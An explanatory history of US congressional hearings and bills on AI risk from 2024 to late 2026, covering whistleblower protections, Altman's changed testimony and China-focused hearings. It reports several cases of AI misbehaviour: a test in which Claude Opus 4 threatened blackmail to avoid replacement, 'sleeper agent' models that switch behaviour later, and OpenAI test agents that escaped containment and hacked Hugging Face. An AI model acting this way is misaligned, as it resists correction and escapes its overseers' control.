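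She also doubted that pursuing AGI made sense. She didn't know what human-level intelligence would mean for a machine, and she preferred models built for particular tasks, which were easier to test and control. Adopting that approach would disrupt the companies' plans more than anything Toner or Saunders had requested.

The sharpest exchange was between Harris and Mitchell, the two witnesses who worked on present harms. Stanford researchers had found images of child sexual abuse in the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that anyone could download. Harris said that Mitchell's employer still hosted copies of the model. Mitchell replied that she hadn't known and wanted to follow up. Harris argued that open models should get no exemption from AI laws because nobody can retrieve a model once it has been openly released. Bengio had made much the same case about catastrophic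 misuse. Mitchell preferred degrees of openness, with some models available only to people who identify themselves or complete training.

### What the senators asked

Seven senators spoke, compared with thirteen at Altman's hearing in May 2023. They were the Democrats Blumenthal, Durbin, Klobuchar and Padilla and the Republicans Hawley, Kennedy and Blackburn, all of whom had also been at the 2023 hearing. Graham and Welch, who had been the warmest supporters of a licensing agency in 2023, did not speak. Members came and went for a vote and other hearings, and Blumenthal asked nearly all the questions in the second half.

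Only Blumenthal questioned Saunders, while Toner, Mitchell and Harris each answered questions from at least four senators. Most of the senators who spoke therefore did not question the witness with the most direct knowledge of work on catastrophic risk.

The senators mostly returned to their own subjects. Klobuchar asked about payment for journalists and about election deepfakes, and complained that the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, was holding up her bills. Padilla asked about new agreements that let the government's AI Safety Institute test models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Blackburn began with online privacy, then asked Toner whether AI that can act by itself poses different dangers from AI that can only think. This was the most open question any senator asked about the risk researchers' subject. Toner said the two were closely related and that all the top companies were working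 on systems that could act. Blackburn then moved on to Tennessee's musicians.

Kennedy was the most likely to need persuading. He asked what good a licence would do and why existing liability law wasn't adequate. Harris and Toner answered him, but nothing he said afterwards suggests that he changed his mind. Durbin, by contrast, wondered whether the government had enough expertise to regulate AI. He replied "I was hoping you would say that" when Harris referred him to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework.

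Most signs suggest that the senators invited these witnesses to support a position they had made public a year earlier. Three of the four witnesses praised that position, and none argued against regulation. Hawley mainly asked Toner to expand on points she had already made, including her argument that competition with China was a poor excuse for doing nothing.

Blumenthal's views had clearly changed since May 2023, when he suggested that Altman's worst fear might be about jobs. He now opened by saying that AGI was far from science fiction, and repeated the forecast that it was one to three years away. He had evidently read the written testimony, so Toner and Saunders may have contributed to his urgency, but he had supported an AI regulator since 2023.

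Blumenthal seemed to learn something about whistleblowers from Toner. She explained that existing protections generally cover reports of lawbreaking, but that many worrying practices at AI companies aren't covered by any law. Blumenthal called this "really important" and restated it in his own words.

At the end he asked the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. Harris said the answer might not matter much, since the same policies were needed anyway, and Blumenthal agreed. That made the framework easier to defend to senators who doubted that AGI was coming, because they did not have to decide whether Saunders was right.

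### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

On 15 May 2025 Chuck Grassley of Iowa, the Republican chair of the full Judiciary Committee, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the Senate with five colleagues from both parties. The bill would bar employers from punishing current or former staff and contractors for reporting certain dangers. A worker could complain to the Labor Department and go to court if it reached no decision within 180 days. Remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay.

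Several provisions match what Saunders had asked for. He had told senators that departing OpenAI employees would lose all their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. He had also attached to his testimony "A Right to Warn", an open letter in which current and former AI company staff asked for freedom to raise concerns.

| What the witnesses or the letter wanted | In the bill |
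|---|---|
| Protection for reporting dangers that break no law (Saunders, Toner) | Included, if the danger is "substantial and specific" |
| Protection from agreements that silence former staff (Saunders) | Included for reports to officials and Congress, since no contract could waive the right |
| A clear point of contact in government (Saunders, Mitchell) | Left out, though workers could go to a regulator, the attorney general or a member of Congress |
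| An anonymous way to raise concerns (the letter) | Left out |
| Freedom to warn the public if other routes fail (the letter) | Left out |

The bill also covers security lapses that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system, like those Saunders described at OpenAI. But the word "specific" could cause trouble for someone in his position. Unlike an engineer who finds that a model helps with a biological weapon, one who thinks the company will be unprepared for AGI in three years might struggle to point to a specific danger, even though the bill would require only a reasonable belief.

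In *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), the office of Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said that severance and nondisclosure agreements discouraged AI company staff from talking to the government, a problem Saunders would have recognised. Even so, the hearing was probably not the main cause of the bill. Hawley, Blackburn and Klobuchar were among the six senators who introduced it, but none of them had asked about whistleblowers at the hearing. Blumenthal had, but he was not one of the six. Grassley, who didn't speak at the hearing, had worked with whistleblowers for years, mostly from government. Schweller (2025) reported in *Congress Introduces “Urgently Needed” AI Whistleblower Bill* that advocates had also been pressing Congress for such a law over the previous year. Saunders's sworn testimony supported the case for such a law, but the sponsors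 could have taken the idea from his letter or from the advocates.

The bill has not advanced since. The Senate sent it to its health, education and labour committee, which Grassley doesn't chair, so he couldn't schedule a vote on it there. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a page that tracks the bill, still listed that referral as the latest action in June 2026. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, both from California, led a matching bill in the House. The American Institute of Physics' tracker, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act of 2025*, listed no action on the House bill after its introduction as of February 2026.

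### The AI Risk Evaluation Act

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their own bill in September 2025, after Republicans had taken the Senate. Its federal testing programme resembles the third-party testing Saunders had requested. The tests for scheming, in which an AI system hides its aims from its supervisors, match his warning about systems that conceal misbehaviour until release. The tests for self-replication may not have come from this hearing, since Altman and Russell had both raised that danger in 2023.

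The bill's order of steps is close to the one Toner recommended to Congress, which was to build up the government's knowledge first and prepare stronger oversight that it could bring in as AI advanced. The bill starts with tests and leaves licensing, which the 2023 framework required, to later recommendations by the energy secretary. Toner's testimony could have encouraged this change, but so could the difficulty of finding votes for a licensing agency, and the bill's text doesn't show which did. Congress has not enacted the bill.

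## Hearings under Republican majorities, January 2025 to August 2026

When the new Congress met in January 2025, Republicans still controlled the House and had won the Senate, which gave them the chair of every committee in both chambers. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had blocked Hawley's Section 230 bill in December 2023, replaced Maria Cantwell of Washington as chair of the Commerce Committee. Tim Scott of South Carolina replaced Sherrod Brown of Ohio at Banking, the committee responsible for export controls. Grassley succeeded Durbin at Judiciary, where Blackburn took over Blumenthal's subcommittee and Hawley took the one on crime and counterterrorism. Blumenthal had chaired the hearings with Bengio, Russell, Toner and Saunders, but would now have to ask a Republican chair if he wanted to call similar witnesses.

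### Altman's second appearance

The Commerce Committee titled its hearing of 8 May 2025 "Winning the AI Race". Cruz wanted it to help senators "find ways to remove restraints on the AI supply chain", according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025). All four witnesses were technology executives: Altman, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Michael Intrator of the cloud computing provider CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft. The strict count includes none of them, and the broad count includes only Altman, because he had warned of catastrophe in earlier years, though he hardly mentioned it at this hearing.

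According to the transcript in Hendrix's Tech Policy Press, Cruz opened by saying that Congress had left the internet mostly alone in the 1990s while Europe regulated it, and that the American economy had pulled far ahead. He promised a bill to create a "regulatory sandbox", which would let companies try out products with some rules relaxed. Tim Sheehy, a Montana Republican, joked that he would worry less about Terminator and Skynet now that he knew the four witnesses were behind the wheel. He then asked each of them to say in five words what they needed from the government.

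Altman's answers were very different from those he had given Blumenthal two years earlier.

| Subject | What Altman said in May 2023 | What Altman said in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | A new agency should grant and withdraw licences | Requiring approval before release would be "disastrous" |
| Safety testing | Models should pass set tests, and outside experts should audit them | Companies are quickly working out the right protocols, which a government body could later adopt |
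| Main request | Regulation of the most capable models | More data centres, chips and electricity, and competitive rules on training data |
| Artificial general intelligence | Systems on the way to it need licences, though current ones don't | OpenAI is confident of reaching it before Trump leaves office |

Altman's position in 2025 is hard to reconcile with his earlier support for licensing. He now thought AGI was less than four years away, so he expected the systems he had wanted to license to arrive soon, yet he no longer wanted the licences. Altman (2025), in *Testimony of Sam Altman*, recalled that his co-founder Greg Brockman had told Cruz's first AI hearing, in 2016, that AGI was 10 to 100 years off. In the three sentences on safety in this four-page statement, Altman acknowledges that more capable AI will create new risks and says that OpenAI deals with these through transparency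 and constant "red-teaming", in which testers try to make a system misbehave.

Fortune (2025) called Altman's testimony "worlds away" from 2023 but added, in fairness to him, that the whole hearing was about beating China. That subject explains some of the difference, but not the written statement, whose content Altman was free to choose.

Altman used the word "disastrous" in reply to a leading question. Cruz asked how harmful it would be to copy Europe with a "heavy-handed prior approval" process, and gave a failed California bill, SB 1047, as an example of the danger. He said the bill had been overwhelmingly defeated, but California's legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it. In his answer, Altman talked about access to data, the supply of chips and the appeal of American products. He did not explain what would go wrong if companies had to pass a safety test before a release, a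 requirement he had once asked for.

When Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether the industry could regulate itself, Altman said no. He said that some policy was good, but that he had become more afraid of it going too far. He agreed with Klobuchar that rules should depend on the level of risk. When Cantwell asked whether the country needed NIST to set AI standards, the other three executives said yes, but Altman said, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful."

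Axios' *AI leaders make their hands off pitch to Capitol Hill* (2025) summed up the executives' message as minimal regulation and maximum government support. Mowshowitz was harsher in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, accusing Altman of opposing all meaningful regulation while acting as if AI had no major downside. That slightly overstates Altman's position, given what he told Schatz, but Altman had stopped asking for anything that could delay one of his own products.

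The Democrats had also changed position. Less than two years after Blumenthal put licences at the centre of his framework, Schatz assured Cruz that nobody on the Democratic side of the committee was proposing European-style approval before release. Cantwell complained about the failure of much smaller measures. The committee had approved seven bills the year before, including one on NIST standards, but they died at the end of the session because, she suggested, Cruz wasn't ready to negotiate.

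### Toner, Beall and Clark on China

Helen Toner testified the day before Altman, at a House Judiciary subcommittee hearing on trade secrets and the "global AI arms race". House Judiciary Committee Democrats' *Protecting Our Edge* lists her with a defence contractor's president, a software lobbyist, a think-tank fellow and an engineering professor. She qualifies for the strict count, as she did the previous September, when she described how OpenAI handled safety. This time she said she would focus on trade secrets and competition in frontier AI, according to CSET's *Testimony Before the U.S. House Committee on the Judiciary*. Export Compliance Daily's *Lawmakers Hear Mixed Feedback on How Best to Protect AI Tech Lead* (2025) reports that she defended the controls on chip exports to China, which she thought had been a huge success or at least showed signs of becoming one.

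Seven weeks later the House's select committee on China gave risk researchers their best hearing of the year, *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican, chaired it. The committee can investigate and recommend, but it can't send a bill to the House floor. The first of its three witnesses, Thomas Mahnken, ran the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a defence think tank. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who had attended Schumer's opening forum, testified as the company's head of policy. Mark Beall led government affairs at the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, and had helped to start the Pentagon's Joint AI Center. Beall belongs in the strict count because his main warning was about losing control of superintelligent AI, while Clark belongs only in the broad one.

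Clark thought developers could build "powerful AI", which he compared to a country of geniuses in a data centre, by late 2026 or early 2027. He argued that America had to build it first because AI systems take on the character of the societies that build them. But he called winning "necessary but not sufficient", because criminals and governments could misuse such systems and the systems could also do things their makers never intended.

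Clark's example of the second danger came from Anthropic's own tests. Researchers gave its newest model, Claude Opus 4, a job at a fictional company and emails implying that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In some runs Claude threatened to reveal the affair. Clark stressed that the test was extreme and that models from every major developer did similar things.

Clark then used the danger to argue for holding China back. He said that American companies look for such behaviour and try to correct it, while Chinese companies mostly make sure that their models follow the party line. Clark (2025), *Testimony of Jack Clark*, supports this with a test of 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons. The latest model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, refused four of them, while two Claude models refused 13 and 12. The comparison supports Clark's claim about safeguards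 against misuse, but Anthropic ran the test itself, on a competitor, and its own models still answered about half of the questions.

It gives much less support to his claim that "we can manage it at home", where "it" is the danger of models acting against their makers' wishes. If every major American model will blackmail someone under pressure, an American victory in the race doesn't remove the problem. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, seems to have noticed this, and asked whether he should worry that his computer might turn on him. Clark told him not to, because companies did this research and published it. Dunn then asked whether a Chinese model could behave well for months and change later. Clark said that it could, and that one of his teams would need about a month to check a single model for this kind of "sleeper agent". "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said, according to the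 House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

Beall avoided the difficulty by describing two races. The first was the contest with China for commercial and military advantage, which he wanted America to win through deregulation, faster adoption and tighter control of chips. The second was the race to superintelligence, which he called "humanity against time" because people might lose control of such a system whoever built it. A country can win the first race by going faster, but that would also bring loss of control closer. So Beall also wanted a classified government programme to measure the risks of weaponisation and loss of control. If uncontrollable systems looked imminent, he wanted a narrow dialogue with Beijing about limits that each side could verify, though he said he wasn't proposing friendship with China.

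Beall's proposal resembled Bourgon's statement to the doomsday forum, which had also combined export controls with an eventual international agreement. But Bourgon had wanted to ban smarter-than-human AI until scientists knew how to make it safe, while Beall asked for measurement first and talks later.

Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, asked Beall what red line America could not let the Chinese cross. Beall said the danger would start when anyone's system could build its own successors, and that the government had to be involved in testing at that point. Moran said he absolutely agreed, then added that America had to win the race.

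Of the fourteen members who asked questions, four, two from each party, asked about AI acting against people's wishes or escaping their control. Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the senior Democrat, had already shown a clip from *The Matrix* and said that no AI, American or Chinese, should come out "until we know it is safe". He was working on a bill to require AGI to share human values and obey human laws. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether a system that any country lost control of could become an independent actor the whole world would have to deal with. Her time ran out, so she requested the answer in writing.

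According to Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI*, such awareness would have been unthinkable months earlier. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quoted in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, called the hearing the most serious discussion of AGI in congressional history. The July 2023 hearing with Bengio and Russell also has a strong claim to that description, but its members had come to hear about AI risk, while members at the later hearing raised the subject themselves when they had come to talk about China.

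Clark asked for stronger export controls, more use of AI in government, and money for testing at NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the new name of the AI Safety Institute. He noted in his written testimony that Anthropic's existing agreement with NIST let the company decide when to release a model. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked whether outside checks should be mandatory for some high-risk uses, even if they only confirmed that a company had met its own standards. Clark said it was "too early", because government and industry first had to agree on the tests, ideally within a year.

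Two years earlier, Amodei, Clark's chief executive, had asked the Senate to require new models to pass tests before release. Anthropic's position had also softened, though much less than Altman's. Earlier in the hearing, Clark had told members that it was hard to emphasise how little time they had to act.

Clark was also inconsistent about whether safety slows AI development. When Dusty Johnson of South Dakota suggested that it must, Clark said the industry had seen no tradeoff so far, since seat belts and airbags had helped to sell cars. Yet he began his answer to Khanna by saying that the question illustrated the challenge of weighing safety against moving quickly. Mahnken saw a tradeoff and favored speed. He suspected that nobody in China was having a conversation like the one at the hearing. He was probably wrong, since two Chinese academics joined Sanders's discussion of AI risk the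 next April.

Ashley Hinson, an Iowa Republican, noted that senior people at Anthropic had held roles in the Biden administration and at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds much of the research on AI risk, and asked how the company managed conflicts of interest. No senator had asked a risk witness about this in 2023. Clark replied that Anthropic had a simple goal, to win the race and make reliable technology, and that it employed people from many backgrounds.

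### The vote on state AI laws

Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, asked at the same hearing about a moratorium on state AI laws. In May the House had passed Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause, added by the House Energy and Commerce Committee, that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI rules for ten years. A week after the committee added the clause, one of its subcommittees held a hearing on AI regulation. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, argued there that America's AI innovators were "getting squeezed" (Thierer 2025, *Adam Thierer Testimony*). In April he had argued against a patchwork of state laws before a House Science subcommittee, at a hearing on DeepSeek that the R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* describes. His May testimony closely matched the clause but can't have prompted it, because the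 committee had already added it.

Beall agreed with LaHood that thousands of state bills would slow American companies, but wanted national safeguards to replace them. Clark also preferred a federal framework. When Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, pressed him, Clark said that without such a framework, Congress should keep open the option of state-level action. Moulton hoped this would inform his colleagues' votes.

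Under the Senate's version, states that enforced AI laws would have risked losing federal funds for broadband and AI infrastructure (Route Fifty, *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium*, 2025). Blackburn objected, partly because Tennessee had its own laws on deepfakes. She and Cruz then agreed on a compromise that would have cut the moratorium to five years and exempted certain kinds of state law (Inside Privacy, *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*). Cantwell said the compromise did nothing for children or consumers and called it "Section 230 on steroids" (IAPP, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*).

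The deal collapsed during an all-night voting session. Early on 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for Blackburn's amendment to remove the moratorium. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against it, according to Reuters' *US Senate strikes AI regulation ban from Trump megabill* (2025). The Senate then passed the bill by 51 to 50.

The 8 May hearing was a poor guide to the Senate's 99-1 vote to strip the moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's tax bill. Cruz, the committee's chair, promised that day to prevent "needless state overregulation". Smith, of Microsoft, warned against state approval requirements and Intrator against a patchwork of rules, and no witness represented the states. Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025) reported that the moratorium was the top priority of companies including Microsoft and Meta,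 and that two White House technology advisers, Michael Kratsios and David Sacks, supported it.

Fewer senators disliked the idea of a moratorium than the 99–1 vote suggests. Cruz voted with the majority after spending weeks trying to save the moratorium. After Blackburn abandoned the compromise, its remaining supporters had little reason to go on record against state child-safety laws for a clause that was going to fail.

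Fear of catastrophe doesn't seem to have decided the Senate's vote to strike the moratorium on state AI regulation. Erie News Now's *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium from Trump agenda* listed academics, advocacy groups, technology workers and state officials among the moratorium's opponents. Some of these opponents worried about AI risk, but the senators who led the opposition talked about children, consumers and local communities. Risk researchers still benefited, since a moratorium could have blocked state laws on dangerous models as well as those on deepfakes.

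In December 2025 Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and told his staff to draft a proposal for a single federal framework that would override those laws.

### Hearings from September 2025 to June 2026

In September 2025, parents whose teenagers had died by suicide after long conversations with chatbots testified to Hawley's subcommittee. The same month, Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, testified on the future of AI to a House Oversight subcommittee (Turner Lee, 2025, *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*).

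China remained the most common subject. In December 2025 Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, appeared before a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee at a hearing on "Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership" (Chhabra 2025, *Statement for the Record*). The House Foreign Affairs Committee held a hearing in January 2026 called "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party". A witness from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a think tank with hawkish views on China, offered to dispel myths that the witness said were leading policymakers towards "a losing path" (FDD 2026, *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*).

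In April 2026, Moolenaar's committee held another AI hearing, on what it called China's campaign to steal America's lead. *Transcript of Representative André Carson's Opening Statement* names three witnesses: Kyle Chan of Brookings, Dmitri Alperovitch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator, and Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. Mahmood described "distillation", in which a developer opens fraudulent accounts with an American company, asks its model huge numbers of questions and trains a new model on the answers. None of the three worked mainly on catastrophic risk.

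On 3 March 2026 a Commerce subcommittee held a hearing titled "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". "Safety" here meant the safety of patients and factory workers. Ted Budd, the North Carolina Republican who chaired the hearing, invited Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists; Damion Shelton of Agility Robotics; Brittany Ng of Siemens; and Mark Muro of Brookings.

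Ng wanted any new rules to treat industrial AI differently from consumer products, and said her company's systems had cut machines' idle time in half. Muro wanted federal support for regional AI clusters. Shelton warned that Chinese humanoid robots sent data to remote servers. Budd asked all four witnesses whether they would benefit from government data in a form AI could use, which suggests he may have been planning a bill.

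Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026) described the hearing as a deliberate turn away from doomsday scenarios. The subcommittee's senior Democrat was Tammy Baldwin, one of only two senators besides the hosts who had attended the 2023 doomsday forum. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, whose report had gone into the record of Altman's first hearing, again sent written comments, asking for formal safety standards.

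The Senate Banking Committee heard from a more varied panel on 11 June 2026, at a hearing titled "AI and the American Dream: Promoting Innovation, Affordability, and American Dominance" (AI Now Institute, *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Sarah Myers West is co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies and helped write the 2024 "shadow report" against the Senate roadmap. She told senators that companies were borrowing so heavily to build AI infrastructure that a downturn could damage pensions, jobs and access to credit, even for people who had never invested in AI.

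Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, asked David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a former National Security Council official, how much policymakers should worry about advanced chips reaching China. He said "very worried", according to the news agency IANS. He also agreed that Congress should pass three export-control bills and congratulated the senators on their bipartisanship. One of the bills, the Chip Security Act, would require chip makers to verify where their advanced chips are. Moolenaar had promoted it at his hearing a year earlier. Bourgon had wanted his chip registry to track chips' locations, among other things, but for a different reason than the senators.

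### Who got the seats

The table gives both counts for five of these panels.

| Date | Committee | Witnesses | Strict count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May 2025 | House Judiciary subcommittee | 5 | 1 (Toner) | 1 |
| 8 May 2025 | Senate Commerce | 4 | 0 | 1 (Altman) |
| 25 June 2025 | House China committee | 3 | 1 (Beall) | 2 (Beall, Clark) |
| 3 March 2026 | Senate Commerce subcommittee | 4 | 0 | 0 |
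| 16 April 2026 | House China committee | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 19 | 2 | 4 |

Risk researchers held two of the 19 seats, a larger share than they had at the Insight Forums. That share can't be applied to the whole period, because Congress held many other AI hearings and the table includes Toner's and Beall's hearings because they testified. Feith and Myers West are in neither count. Chhabra would add one to the broad count if his national security work at Anthropic qualifies as safety work, which is debatable.

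Nine of the 19 witnesses worked for companies, eight came from think tanks or universities, one represented a software trade association, and Beall came from an advocacy group. Several of the think-tank witnesses specialised in China or defence. Parents and critics of corporate power such as Myers West testified at other hearings, where they described harm that had already happened or that might soon affect people's savings.

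Toner, Beall, Clark, Chhabra and Altman all testified at hearings that committees had called to discuss how America could stay ahead of China.

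## Briefings and hearings after the Hugging Face attack, September 2026 onward

In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack the company. Some members of Congress already knew Hugging Face because its chief executive, Clément Delangue, had testified to the House Science Committee in 2023. In December 2023, Bengio had admitted to senators that nobody could be fully confident about dangers that researchers hadn't reproduced in a laboratory. The break-in was far less serious than the catastrophe Bengio feared, but members could no longer dismiss the risk of AI systems escaping their developers' control as pure speculation.

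### The first bills and the investigators

House members responded within days. Henrys described two bipartisan bills in *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in a "loss-of-control scenario", where the model had done something risky that its developer didn't intend. The other bill, from six House members, would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. In the Senate, Mark Warner of Virginia, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, had proposed mandatory testing by the National Security Agency shortly before OpenAI disclosed the attack.

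Moran, a Texas Republican, had agreed with Mark Beall in June 2025 that the danger would start when AI could build its own successors. Thirteen months later he was sponsoring a bill about loss of control. Beall may have influenced him, but the attack is the simpler explanation, because the bill followed it by a few weeks and would apply when a model does something harmful, whether or not it can build a successor.

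The following week Maria Cantwell raised the attack at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing. According to the committee, she discussed the need for strong federal testing with Asad Ramzanali, a technology policy specialist at Vanderbilt University. Ramzanali isn't a risk researcher, so neither count includes him.

Risk researchers who spoke to senators in 2023 had mostly argued about future systems, but in September 2026 some could report on an attack they had investigated. OpenAI had let a small outside team examine the attack. Its members were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks, had published a report in May 2026 on 44 incidents in which companies' agents acted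 against their users' intentions. After the attack, it asked companies to log such incidents and to have independent researchers lead or review the investigation of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

### Coxon's resignation and a divided Congress

Jacob Coxon quit on 8 September 2026 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", according to The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act*. Four days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk said within hours that they agreed.

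Two senators with almost opposite politics immediately used such warnings, which researchers had published rather than given in testimony. In a letter to colleagues, Sanders cited Coxon's post on X as a reason to hold a briefing. Josh Hawley wrote to Altman on 9 September to open an investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and mentioned three Anthropic researchers who had publicly put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Hawley wanted answers to 16 questions by 1 October, as well as internal documents, according to *OpenAI faces GOP-led Senate investigation into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026).

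Congress returned from its recess on 14 September, when the House had only four legislative days left before members went home to campaign for the November elections. House Speaker Mike Johnson had told CNN that emergency regulation would lose the race to China. Anna Paulina Luna of Florida, a fellow Republican, wanted a special session on AI. The House was due to vote that week on an AI infrastructure bill, but its purpose was to protect households from higher electricity prices caused by data centres, according to WYSO's *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026).

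Schumer, now the minority leader, demanded a classified briefing for all senators on cyberattacks, the testing of advanced models and Chinese access to chips. In 2023, as majority leader, he had been able to organise nine forums himself.

### Sanders's public panel and private briefing

Sanders was holding events on AI before the attack. On 18 November 2025 he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, at Georgetown University. They discussed unemployment, chatbots as companions and wars between robot armies, according to The Georgetown Voice's *Do you think that is what Mr. Musk and Mr. Bezos had* (2025). Sanders said the struggle over AI was about who controls it and who benefits from it. By the end of his livestreamed panel on 29 April 2026, he was describing a global crisis that concerned "the survival of the human race".

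The panelists were Max Tegmark, David Krueger of the Université de Montréal, Zeng Yi of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Broadband Breakfast reported that all four agreed Hinton wasn't exaggerating when he put the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10% to 20%. Tegmark thought the risk of civilisation collapsing was probably much higher. Krueger said governments had done little in response to three years of warnings.

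The panellists reached similar conclusions for different reasons. Tegmark worried about companies building machines that outperform people at every job without knowing how to control them. Zeng thought even current systems posed catastrophic risks, because people overestimate how much the systems understand. Xue rejected the idea of a race between the United States and China and wanted the two countries to cooperate on safety research. No senator at the 2025 hearings on China had heard a Chinese expert make that argument in person, but members of Congress could hear it by watching Sanders's panel.

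For 16 September Sanders chose a private session.

| | 29 April 2026 | 16 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Audience | The public, by livestream | Senators, in private |
| Speakers | Tegmark, Krueger, Zeng, Xue | Hinton, Tegmark, Cotra |
| Speakers from AI companies | None | None scheduled |
| Time | About 75 minutes | One hour planned |
| Main occasion | An expected Trump–Xi summit | The Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation |

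Three people shared an hour, so each had at most 20 minutes, including answers to questions. That was almost three times the average at the 2023 forum on doomsday scenarios. Stan noted that nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta was scheduled to speak. There was also no sceptic like Ng or Casado, who both attended the 2023 forum.

It is much harder to establish which senators came, and a private session doesn't have to keep a list of who attended. Sanders addressed his letter to senators generally, and Curi (2026), in *Sanders convenes senators for AI briefing amid mounting alarm*, called the event bipartisan a week before it happened, so "bipartisan" could describe the invitation rather than the audience. The number of Republicans who attended matters because a briefing for senators who already agreed with Sanders would have changed little.

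Tegmark told Fox News Digital afterwards that lawmakers were taking AI risks more seriously and that he wanted an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). Marcus had asked for a similar safety review at Altman's first hearing. Tegmark isn't a neutral judge of lawmakers' attitudes, since his Future of Life Institute was campaigning for such rules. It had organised the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington the day before, where Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, spoke one after the other to nearly 300 people.

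Sanders and Bannon agreed that AI companies needed to be restrained, but they agreed on little else. Sanders feared that AI would escape human control and hoped Trump and Xi would negotiate a treaty to pause advanced development. Bannon told the audience that he and his allies weren't "doomers". He wanted Chinese nationals out of American laboratories and an end to exchanges of chips and knowledge. These measures would make such a treaty harder to reach.

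Sanders organised his own events because, as a member of the minority, he couldn't call a hearing. He could suggest a witness for a Republican's hearing, but the chair would choose the subject. At his own events he could choose the subject and all the speakers, but he couldn't compel a company to attend, put anyone under oath or hold a committee vote afterwards. For example, he leads the minority on the committee that received the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but he can't schedule a vote on it.

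Sanders had evidently made up his mind before the private briefing. Curi's article, published a week earlier, called him the lawmaker behind legislation to pause AI development, and at the assembly he announced another bill, which would permanently ban superintelligence. On 23 September he and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House, unveiled the bill, which would also create a federal agency to oversee advanced AI, according to PBS News' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Hinton and the others were at the briefing to persuade Sanders's colleagues. If risk researchers influenced Sanders, they probably did so between his conversation with Hinton in November 2025 and the panel in April, as his emphasis shifted from who owns AI to whether people would survive it.

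### The "Rogue AI" hearing of 30 September

Besides the Judiciary subcommittee he had used for earlier AI hearings, Hawley chaired a Homeland Security subcommittee responsible for disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. On 30 September he used it for a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) lists all five witnesses.

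| Witness | Position | Strict count | Main request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chris Painter | President of METR | Yes | More public information on capabilities, safeguards and incidents |
| Marius Hobbhahn | Chief executive of Apollo Research | Yes | Independent evaluators inside AI companies |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Executive director of the AI Futures Project | Yes | Compulsory disclosure and less computing for AI research |
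| Paul Ohm | Law professor at Georgetown University | No | Strict liability for serious harm |
| Kurt Gaudette | Senior vice president of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm | No | Better sharing of information about attacks |

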